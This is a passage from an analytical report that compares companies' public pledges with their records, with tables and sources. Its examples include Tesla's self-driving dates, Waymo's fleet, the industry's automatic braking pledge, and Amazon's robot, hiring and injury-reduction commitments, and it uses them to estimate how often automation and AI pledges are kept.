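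Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they count against assuming that the outside auditors AI companies have promised to hire will make the models safer. Auditors may check that a company has a procedure without checking whether it works.

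King still thinks independent checks matter. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argues that successful programmes often combine them with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care's record is consistent with that view if certification was introduced without enough such pressure.

### The Business Roundtable's statement

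In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Its 181 signatories promised to deliver value to all "stakeholders", including workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read more than 600 corporate documents covering the next two years, looking for signs of change at the 128 signatories that were publicly traded in the United States. Of the 105 companies that updated their governance guidelines in that time, nine changed the language about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. None of the 128 tied directors' pay to the interests of any group other than shareholders.

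Shareholders at 26 of the companies filed proposals asking how the company would carry out the statement. Every company opposed the proposals. None accepted that signing required any change, and most explicitly denied that it did.

The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, wrote after a year that "companies have held to their commitments". That can be true even if everything Bebchuk and Tallarita found is correct, because a company that believes it already treats its workers well can sign, change nothing and consider the promise kept. Bebchuk and Tallarita had criticised the statement before they began their study, and governance documents are an indirect measure of how a company treats people. But *An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* examined outcomes and also found very limited evidence of gains for other stakeholders, while executive pay rose significantly.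 The statement is too vague to calculate how often companies kept it, but its added effect looks close to zero.

### Starting rates for automation

The emissions rate applies best to automation that companies can already buy, such as a proven sorting machine that a warehouse operator plans to install by a given year. It is too high for a product that nobody has yet made work. Firms knew how to cut emissions by a quarter in 2020, whereas a developer of driverless cars may not know what problems remain.

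For commitments to limit automation, the egg pledges due in 2025 are a better guide than the full set of egg pledges, because that batch included many large companies facing a difficult change. A reasonable starting rate is about 35% of pledges kept, though the evidence is thin and the plausible range is wide. Pledges to limit frontier AI may be kept even less often, because holding back a model can cost a developer far more than an egg pledge costs a supermarket.

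Where more directly relevant evidence exists, it should take precedence over these figures. Examples include the results of carmakers' joint pledge on automatic braking and the scores researchers have given AI companies.

| Kind of pledge | Closest record | Starting rate | How far it carries over to automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated target, existing technology | Emissions targets | 61% to 72% | Fairly well, for machines already on sale |
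| Dated target, unproven technology | None | Below 61% | Emissions targets supply only a ceiling |
| Limit | Cage-free eggs and Better Chicken Commitments | About 35%, with a range from 6% to 64% | Moderately where the limit is cheap to keep; probably too high for frontier AI |
| Process promise | Responsible Care | No count of steps completed; no measurable gain in results | Well, as a warning that completing a step may change little |
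| Broad principle | Business Roundtable statement | Cannot be judged; 9 of 105 companies changed their stated purpose | Well, for statements such as the Ditchley principles |
| Promise about jobs | None | None | Requires evidence from workplaces that automated |

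## Checking the record on vehicles: self-driving dates and the automatic braking pledge

In 2016 Tesla promised a car that could drive itself across the United States, which it has yet to deliver. That same year 20 carmakers, including Tesla, promised to fit nearly all their new cars with automatic emergency braking, and all 20 did. These records help fill the gap in the base rates for unproven technology.

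### Tesla's dates

Tesla sells a software package called Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite the name, the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over. For more than a decade, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been predicting unsupervised driving, in which no person in or near the car has that responsibility. The table lists the main dated targets since 2016. Most of those up to 2025 come from *Musk says Tesla unsupervised FSD will be ‘widespread’ in the US*, a spring 2026 article from Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that is often scathing about Musk's forecasts.

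| Date said | Target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | A fully autonomous drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Broken |
| 2018 | A cross-country drive within three to six months | Broken |
| 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road by 2020 | Broken |
| 2019 | FSD "feature complete" by the end of the year | Broken at the deadline, and too vague to judge since |
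| 2020 | Basic functions for "level 5" autonomy (driving anywhere without human help) by the end of the year | Broken |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised driving launched by June 2025 | Kept late, in early 2026 |
| January 2026 | Approval of FSD in Europe and China in February | Broken in China; late and partial in Europe |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, "probably in the fourth quarter" | Revised before it applied |
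| April 2026 | Version 15 of the software by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Kept |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised robotaxis in "a dozen or so states" by the end of 2026 | Not yet due; two states so far |
| Spring 2026 | Unsupervised driving "widespread" in the US by the end of 2026 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, inside Robotaxi areas | Not yet due |
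| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving that works "everywhere on Earth next year" | Not yet due |

Nine of these targets have a known outcome, and Tesla met one on time, the release of version 15, which began reaching North American customers on 21 November, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). One in nine understates how often Tesla meets its dates in general, because Electrek was collecting failures and several rows describe the same undelivered product. The list is better evidence about that one product, which Musk has repeatedly described as close.

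Musk's predicted wait for self-driving cars has barely changed. In 2015 he expected "complete autonomy" within two years, and most later targets were between a few months and two years away. The target date slipped by about a year for every year that passed, whereas the remaining time should have shrunk, at least slowly, if Musk had simply underestimated a hard project. For most of the decade, customers could therefore learn almost nothing from a new date about when they would get the product.

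The January 2025 target is harder to code. Musk told investors that month that Tesla would launch unsupervised driving as a paid service in Austin, Texas, in June. Tesla opened a robotaxi service there in June, but with a safety monitor inside each car, so the launch did not meet the target. Tesla began running some cars without a monitor inside in early 2026, so the target counts as kept late. Electrek put the driverless fleet at about 30 cars in three Texas cities that spring, using figures from the website Robotaxi Tracker.

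The forecast for Europe and China depended on regulators as well as Tesla. As 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, Musk told the World Economic Forum on 22 January that he expected approval in both places the following month. In December he still hoped for approval in China and across the EU before the end of the year.

### A later date for a smaller product

On an investor call in April 2026, a questioner asked Musk when unsupervised driving would reach customers' own cars. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) reports that he replied, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter." This answer is so hedged that it barely counts as a pledge. Less than a month later, he told a transport conference in Tel Aviv that unsupervised driving would "probably be widespread" in the United States by the end of the year.

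Musk attributed the delay to complex intersections, bad road markings and weather, and said Tesla would have to confirm that each area was safe before opening it. He also argued that it made no sense to deploy the system at large scale when Tesla knew that "major architectural improvements" were coming in version 15. Electrek called this a "perpetual delay machine", because software always has another improvement on the way. That objection is unfair here because Musk named a particular version and gave a date for it, and Tesla released it by then. The objection will be much stronger if Tesla now cites version 16 as a reason to wait.

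In January 2026 Musk also raised the amount of driving data he said Tesla needed before unsupervised driving would be safe, from 6 billion miles to 10 billion. By April Tesla's cars had nearly reached the higher figure.

On 21 October, Tesla postponed the release again. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI work, told investors that unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. The planned release had also become more limited, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. Owners will first be able to add their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet, so a car will drive itself only where Tesla's Robotaxi service operates. In October the service covered small parts of six metropolitan areas, largely avoiding highways and areas that are harder to drive in. In Miami it covered mostly West Miami and a strip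 towards two suburbs.

If Tesla meets the new date, it will have kept its October 2026 pledge but still not delivered what it began selling in 2016. Lambert describes that product as a car whose owner could sleep in the back on the way to any destination. A researcher who recorded both promises only as "unsupervised driving in customers' cars" would miss this difference.

Some buyers will not get even the smaller version without new equipment. Tesla announced in 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In April 2026 Musk conceded that cars with Hardware 3, a computer introduced in 2019, "simply do not have the capability", because it has one eighth of the memory bandwidth of the next model. Tesla is offering those owners discounted trade-ins, or an upgrade that replaces the computer and all the cameras. Tesla cannot excuse the 2016 claim by saying it needed more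 time, because the claim was about cars that already existed.

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, points out that this was Musk's personal forecast, separate from company guidance, and that each country sets its own rules. The forecast could come true in a weak sense if the software could drive anywhere but few governments allowed it to. When a shareholder asked minutes later about owning a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, Musk was much more cautious, saying, "We have to be careful about the expansion."

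Tesla had announced in November that it would sell Cybercabs to individuals by the end of the year. At the company's shareholder meeting, Musk promised only "a few" sales in December and more in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Tesla's staff can free a stuck car remotely, but the software that would let an owner do it is unfinished. Tesla didn't specify a number of sales in November, so a few would technically meet its target.

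### What Tesla delivered

Many people pay for Tesla's FSD software, but all of them must still supervise the car. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026, up 67% in a year, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). More than three quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription. Nine EU countries had approved the software, and it had over 100,000 users there.

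The driverless service has also grown quickly from a small base. Tesla began carrying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September, and by December its robotaxis operated in eight cities in Texas and Florida. 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), citing Tesla's figures, reports that the robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the end of September and 10 million by December. That implies growth of about 20% a week for nine weeks. Musk was wrong about when driverless Teslas would arrive, as were people who concluded that they never would.

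Tesla also reports that the service's cars injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the cars had driven only about 3 million miles by then, mostly on easier roads, and the figures are Tesla's own.

### Waymo and California's trip data

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, aimed to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that in October it was providing more than half a million a week with about 4,000 cars, or roughly 125 rides per car. At that rate, a million rides would take 8,000 cars, the fleet Waymo reportedly wanted by the end of December. To reach its target, Waymo would have had to double its fleet in about ten weeks and keep the new cars as busy as the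 existing ones.

The news site Semafor reported the fleet targets of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, citing people familiar with Waymo's plans. They are not pledges, so missing them would not break a commitment. The size of the current fleet is also uncertain because Waymo does not publish exact numbers, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month*. Counts of the cities it serves vary with the definition of a city. Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas in September, Stumpf counted 15 major cities, and Compton (2026) reported 14 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

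California's count is firmer because robotaxi companies that carry passengers there must report their trips to the state's Public Utilities Commission, which publishes the data every quarter. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the national weekly total was only slightly above half a million, California accounted for most of it.

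September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier, which is fast growth but far from doubling in ten weeks. It was only about 8% above the weekly peak Waymo reached in April. Ridership had dipped in July and August, after Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

The same reports contain figures that a company would be unlikely to advertise. Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California that quarter, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars to serve new areas. If demand is the problem, adding thousands of cars will not by itself produce a million rides. Waymo also reported 201 collisions, down from 291, although its cars drove 18% more miles. Waymo supplies these numbers itself, but it must report them on a fixed schedule and in a fixed format, so it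 cannot skip a bad quarter.

Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver in every car. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to release the data that California requires from more automated systems, but doubts about whether the cars are ready would explain it equally well.

Waymo missed an older target by a wide margin. In 2018 it announced a plan with Jaguar to build up to 20,000 electric robotaxis in the first two years of production, starting in 2020, and estimated that they could provide a million trips a day. Eight years later, Waymo was providing about 500,000 trips a week. "Up to 20,000" sets no minimum, so the plan was hard to break in a strict sense, but anyone who relied on it would have been badly misled. Waymo's advantage over Tesla is mainly in what it built, since its early forecasts were also far too optimistic.

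### Ford, Cruise and Aurora

Other developers of self-driving vehicles set dates too, and the results range from a late delivery to a closed business.

| Company | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | A fully autonomous vehicle in a commercial ride service in 2021 (announced in 2016) | Postponed to 2022, then dropped when Ford closed down its developer, Argo AI, that year |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM) | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 (announced in 2017) | Postponed in 2019; small paid driverless service in San Francisco from 2022; GM stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
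| Aurora | Driverless trucks in commercial service in late 2023 (announced in 2021) | Kept late, in spring 2025, between Dallas and Houston |

Aurora came closest to its target date, launching about a year and a half late. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although it maintained that its system did not need one. Whether those later trips counted as driverless depends on whether the term requires an empty seat or only that the person in it does not drive.

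Cruise shows the risk of relying on a company's own account of its results. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise described the collision to journalists without mentioning the dragging. Its staff showed regulators a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, and a law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that connection problems had sometimes interrupted the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted to giving federal investigators a false report.

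Cruise had never promised a crash-free service, so the crash itself did not break a pledge. But the public had been judging Cruise's progress largely from information Cruise supplied.

### The automatic braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. By 2015 several carmakers sold it, often on expensive models or as an optional extra. That September, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, challenged the industry to make it standard.

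Twenty carmakers, with more than 99% of the American market, agreed to the braking pledge the following year. The deadline for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds was the production year beginning on 1 September 2022, according to NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers*. Heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds, had three more years. Carmakers could also exclude vehicles with manual gearboxes until the production year beginning in September 2024.

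"Virtually all" meant at least 95% of the vehicles a company produced. The pledge also included a performance test with two trials, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph. A car had to slow by at least 10 mph in one trial or by at least 5 mph in both, so a car that hit the obstacle at 15 mph in the 25 mph trial could still pass. The driver warning also had to meet some of NHTSA's existing timing requirements. Carmakers themselves attested that their systems met these standards.

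Each carmaker reported its percentage every year until it reached 95%, and IIHS published the results by name. Consumer Reports, a magazine and testing organisation, helped monitor progress. The table gives the share of vehicles under 8,500 pounds that had automatic braking, for Tesla and for the companies that started slowly. Each year ends on 31 August, and some later figures repeat earlier ones because companies that had reached 95% could stop reporting.

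| Carmaker | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ford | 65% | 91% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Kia | 59% | 75% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| Mitsubishi | 5% | 39% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | 10% | 14% | 43% | 96% | 96% |
| General Motors | 29% | 47% | 58% | 73% | 98% |
| Porsche | 38% | 55% | 59% | 70% | 96% |
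| Maserati | 69% | 48% | 72% | 71% | 96% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% | 99% |

In 2020 it looked doubtful that a quarter of the signatories would meet the pledge. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reported that ten carmakers had finished early, but five had equipped fewer than half of their vehicles. Consumer Reports singled out Fiat Chrysler and demanded that the lagging carmakers explain how they would catch up. Jaguar Land Rover's reported figures of zero are misleading because every 2021 model came with automatic braking. None of its cars counted because the company had not confirmed that its systems passed the test.

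Stellantis raised the share of its vehicles with automatic braking from 43% to 96% in one year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). Honda slipped from 96% to 93% because of supply problems, and four companies were still between 70% and 75% with a year left to meet the pledge. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all 20 carmakers had met it, each at 95% or more.

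The late surge suggests that the pledge had some added effect. Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes-Benz had automatic braking on nearly all their vehicles by 2019 and might well have fitted it without the pledge. But GM, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover each gained between 24 and 26 percentage points in the final year, and Porsche and Maserati finished at 96%, just above the pledge's threshold. Companies that were only following customer demand would have had no particular reason to arrive together at the deadline. Some of the surge may also have occurred because the supply problems that had affected Honda eased.

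IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced on 2 December that Stellantis had become the last company to meet the automatic braking pledge, by equipping all its vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds. The pledge is less impressive for these heavier vehicles than it first appears, because it set no separate threshold for them. A company only had to equip 95% of its whole production, and most carmakers sell far more light vehicles than heavy ones. GM already met the final goal in 2023 with automatic braking on just 6% of its heavier vehicles.

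In 2016, NHTSA told the public that the brakes would be standard on "virtually all trucks" in that class by September 2025. The carmakers kept their pledge under the terms the monitors applied. Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis also kept it as NHTSA described it, but we can't judge whether Ford and GM did without newer figures.

### A weak standard early or a strong one late?

In January 2016, before the carmakers had signed the pledge, Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA for a binding rule, arguing that nobody could enforce a voluntary agreement. NHTSA refused in 2017, partly because it expected the pledge to bring the brakes to market sooner. The pledge therefore helped delay regulation.

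Critics also thought the standard was too low. A system could pass without detecting pedestrians or working at highway speeds, and in 2020 Consumer Reports urged NHTSA to require both by 2025. IIHS found in 2022 that most pedestrian systems worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common. By then most manufacturers' standard systems were earning the top score in the IIHS braking test, so the test no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. Those scores weaken the complaint a little, since they show carmakers were building better braking systems than they had promised.

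Even basic automatic braking prevents many crashes. IIHS research found that systems combining a warning with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by half, and the institute expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. The institute helped broker the pledge, and its forecast depends on an assumption about how quickly automatic braking would have spread without the pledge.

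NHTSA estimated in 2016 that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a rule could. That estimate now looks low. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024. The rule gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply, six years after all 20 carmakers in the pledge had met it for lighter vehicles.

That six-year lead overstates the pledge's benefit, because the rule might have come earlier without the pledge. The rule will have taken just under eight years from Congress's order to the 2029 deadline. If NHTSA had begun in early 2016 and worked at the same pace, a rule would have taken effect in about 2024, only a year or so after the pledge did. But NHTSA seldom works even that fast without pressure. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between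 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had completed six, all of them late. The pledge probably brought basic automatic braking to cheaper cars several years sooner but somewhat delayed a stronger requirement.

The stronger requirement, a 2024 rule for new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, may now be delayed further. It requires them to be able to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The headline of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes the extension as settled, but the agency is still collecting comments and the 2029 deadline stands until it issues a final decision. NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that current systems struggle at high speed and in low light, and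 that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected".

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group found it "particularly confounding" that the government was also speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking too. NHTSA could answer that robotaxis carry more sensors than ordinary cars. Still, if the agency is right about the technology, an industry that easily met a low standard has spent years failing to meet a higher one that the pledge gave it no reason to pursue.

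### Why the braking pledge did better

The braking pledge required carmakers to install a known device, which is much easier than inventing one, as self-driving required. In 2016 a carmaker that wanted automatic brakes could buy the parts, test them and work out the cost per car, but nobody could buy a system that drove unsupervised in any city and any weather. Carmakers that were behind on the braking pledge could therefore catch up within a year by changing what they installed, while Tesla could not catch up on self-driving with a few months of extra effort. So being behind schedule was a poor predictor of failure for the braking pledge but a good one for self-driving cars.

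Tesla's two records are easy to compare because both come from the same company under the same chief executive. Tesla missed nearly all its self-driving dates, but in 2019 it was among the first four companies to meet the braking pledge. Anyone predicting both results from a general judgement of Tesla's honesty or competence would have got one of them wrong. GM also kept its braking pledge in the same year that Cruise lost its permits.

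The braking pledge also had better terms. It included a percentage, a test and a deadline six years away, and outsiders published each company's progress every year. Musk's targets typically allowed less than two years and used phrases such as "feature complete" that Tesla could interpret as it liked. Clearer terms would not have made the drive to New York possible, but they would have made it harder for Tesla to obscure the failure by offering a more limited product under the same name.

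The incentives also differed. A carmaker gained little from promising automatic brakes early, and because almost the whole industry had signed the pledge, it did not have to worry that rivals would save money by leaving them out. Tesla had much more to gain from promising an early date, as it was selling Full Self-Driving years before the software could do what the name implied.

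## Checking the record on warehouses and ports: robots and jobs

No base rate exists for how often companies keep promises about jobs, so the evidence has to come from employers that automated. Amazon, the second-largest private employer in the United States after Walmart, has almost 1.2 million workers there and has used warehouse robots since it bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. Its executives have long said that robots help workers and create jobs. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported internal plans to avoid hiring hundreds of thousands of people. Both accounts could be accurate, because Amazon could employ more people than it does now but fewer than it would need without the robots.

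### What Amazon told the public and its board

In 2024 Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, called the idea of a battle between robots and humans in its warehouses a "myth". The next year a journalist asked him whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might employ fewer as robots took on more of the work. Brady answered that it "could have a thousand [employees] or more" and, when pressed, said, "Not less" (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*). He reasoned that robots would let each warehouse process more orders, leaving more errors for people to fix and more machines to maintain. At the same event he promised that "we will never run out of things to do for our employees" (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*).

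The internal documents describe a different ambition, according to the *Times* article, much of which Picciano reproduces in *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*. Amazon's automation team expected that by 2027 the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States whom it would otherwise need, saving about 30 cents on each item it delivered. In 2024 executives told the board they hoped robots would let Amazon keep its American workforce flat while selling twice as many products by 2033. The *Times* translated that into more than 600,000 people Amazon would not need to hire. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

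Staff also discussed how to talk about the plans. They considered replacing "automation" and "A.I." with "advanced technology", and "robot" with "cobot", which suggests a machine that collaborates with people. Amazon denied insisting that executives avoid certain terms.

Amazon spokesperson Kelly Nantel replied that the papers "appear to reflect the perspective of just one team" and not the company's overall hiring strategy, according to Gizmodo's *Leaked Amazon Plans Say Robots Will Help It Avoid Hiring 600,000 Workers*. Her caution is reasonable for the 160,000 and 75% figures, since a robotics department that wants a budget of billions has a motive to promise large savings. It is less convincing for the 600,000 figure, because executives shared the hope behind it with the board. Nantel also said Amazon would hire 250,000 people for the 2025 holiday season, but the company declined to say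 how many of those jobs would be permanent.

### How 600,000 jobs can vanish without anyone losing one

The figures in the *Times* report are enough to reconstruct the planners' reasoning roughly.

| Scenario | US workers | Products sold (today = 100) | Products per worker (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.2 million | 100 | 100 |
| 2033, without the new robots | 1.8 million | 200 | 133 |
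| 2033, with the new robots | 1.2 million | 200 | 200 |

In its public statements, Amazon compares its planned workforce with today's. By that measure, the plan leaves headcount unchanged, at 1.2 million now and in 2033. Amazon's planners compared it with the workforce the company would otherwise have needed. By that measure, the planned workforce is a third smaller, a difference of 600,000 jobs. Many headlines called this replacement, although most of those jobs have never existed.

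The planners' baseline is also a guess. It assumes that Amazon's sales would double even without the robots, but cheaper and faster delivery may bring in some of the extra orders. If sales would grow by only 50% without the robots, and each worker would still handle 33% more products than today, Amazon would need 1.35 million people (1.2 million × 1.5 ÷ 1.33), and the robots would have prevented 150,000 hires instead of 600,000. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, made a related argument when he told the *Times* that the company has used savings from automation to create jobs elsewhere, for example in rural delivery depots.

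Current workers can rely on a promise of no layoffs, but it doesn't help applicants or towns counting on future jobs. The *Times* interviewed a 28-year-old man who lived near Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia. He had passed the first screening for a job but had not seen one listed there in five months. He did not know that Amazon planned to shrink the site's workforce by not replacing people who leave.

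Stone Mountain also tests Brady's "not less", which is a stronger claim than a promise of no layoffs. The site had about 4,000 workers in 2025. An internal analysis projected that after Amazon installed its new robots, the site would process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees. Each remaining worker would handle up to 57% more items (1.1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.57). Amazon said that the final number could change and that some sites would have more employees after their refit. If Stone Mountain does end up with 2,800 workers, Brady will have been wrong about that warehouse even though Amazon will have dismissed nobody.

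Outsiders can check employment at each larger American warehouse. Employers must report the site's injuries and average employment for the year to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, which publishes the reports.

The template for the refits is a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, where Amazon uses about 1,000 robots. According to the documents, automation left its workforce a quarter smaller in 2024 than it would otherwise have been, and was projected to leave it about half as large in 2026. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. Shreveport opened as a new warehouse, so it counted as adding jobs in Louisiana even though it employed fewer people than an older design would have. More than 160 of its 2,000 positions, or about 8%, were for robot technicians, who earned at least $24.45 an hour, compared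 with a starting wage of $19.50 for regular hourly staff.

### Headcount, robots and layoffs

Robots did not stop Amazon's warehouse workforce from growing up to 2024. Amazon reported hours at its American warehouses and delivery sites equal to 649,293 full-time jobs that year, 10% more than in 2023 and 55% more than in 2020. Its total workforce looks flatter, with about 1.6 million employees worldwide at the end of 2021, after a surge in pandemic hiring, and "more than 1.5 million" in its 2025 sustainability report. Its North American sales rose by about half between 2021 and 2025, partly because of inflation. This combination of rising sales and a roughly flat headcount resembles the pattern executives described to the board, but it began before most of the new robots arrived.

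Del Rey cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found Amazon had fewer employees per site than at any time in 16 years. Some of that decline comes from the many small delivery stations Amazon has opened.

Amazon had about a million robots in 2025. By November 2026 it had "well over a million, maybe even 1.5 million", roughly as many as its operations staff, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*. These numbers are imprecise, and a robot that carries shelves is not equivalent to a worker. Amazon also planned to take on 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States in 2026, up from 250,000 the year before, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. This increase is evidence against a collapse in warehouse work, but it would fit a shift from permanent staff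 to temporary ones, which the documents anticipated at Stone Mountain.

The large layoffs have been in offices. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more early in 2026, and smaller rounds followed. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reported cuts in customer service and retail engineering in October 2026. *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) reported that the company eliminated about 300 roles in its stores team that December, as well as some in human resources.

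These cuts don't break Brady's promise, which was about warehouses. Amazon had also been more candid with its office staff. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in June 2025 that he expected AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce". The cuts fit his forecast, though Amazon attributed the first round to removing layers of management and moving money to its biggest investments.

The figure of 160,000 avoided hires by 2027 is itself a forecast about automation, and such forecasts often prove too early, so this one may too. The day after the *Times* published its report, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. On 25 February 2026, Amazon updated the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), to say that it no longer used Blue Jay but would use the underlying technology in other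 projects.

### The pledge to halve injuries

Amazon has made one promise about its warehouses with both a number and a date. In May 2021, it launched a health programme "with the aim of cutting recordable incident rates by 50 percent by 2025" (Amazon 2021). A recordable incident is a work injury or illness that requires more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal job, and the rate is the number of incidents per 100 full-time workers in a year.

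The announcement did not specify a starting year. Amazon now measures its progress from 2019, when the rate was as high as 8.7, according to The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025). Its critics measure from 2020, the last full year before the pledge. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, calculated a rate of 6.6 for 2020 and 6.0 for 2024 from Amazon's filings with OSHA.

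Amazon reported that its recordable rate fell in 2025 by 16% in American warehousing and by 19% in its American delivery business. Applying those reductions to the coalition's 6.0 gives a 2025 rate of about 5.

| Starting year | Rate at the start | Half of that | Estimated US rate in 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7 | 4.35 | About 5 | About 43% |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 3.3 | About 5 | About 24% |

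Amazon missed the target from either starting year, so the commitment is coded "broken". The company's own worldwide figure is also a 43% reduction since 2019. Only its American delivery business beat 50%, with a 59% reduction, while its American warehouses achieved 39%. If "by 2025" means before that year began, Amazon missed by more, because the worldwide reduction was 34% at the end of 2024. When the company published its 2025 results, it reported the 43% but left out the 50% target, much as many firms stopped mentioning their 2020 emissions targets.

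Injuries spiked in 2019, so measuring from that year makes the trend look better for Amazon. The rate was unusually low in 2020, possibly because Amazon relaxed its production targets during the pandemic, so measuring from that year makes the trend look worse. A Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders found that Amazon's researchers had recommended reducing injuries by easing the pressure on workers, and that the company's leaders mostly rejected the idea. Amazon called the committee's interim report "wrong on the facts" and accused it of using outdated data and unverified anecdotes.

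A 43% reduction would still be a large improvement, but it is harder to interpret because the mix of injuries changed. Amazon puts more emphasis on injuries that require time off, which it reports have fallen by 70% worldwide since 2019. The coalition also found a steep fall in the United States, from 2.6 per 100 workers in 2020 to 1.2 in 2024. Over the same four years, injuries that put a worker on light duty rose from 3.3 to 4.5 per 100. Some injuries may have become milder. Amazon may also have become better at finding light tasks for injured workers who would once have stayed at home, which would lower the rate of time-off injuries without preventing any injuries.

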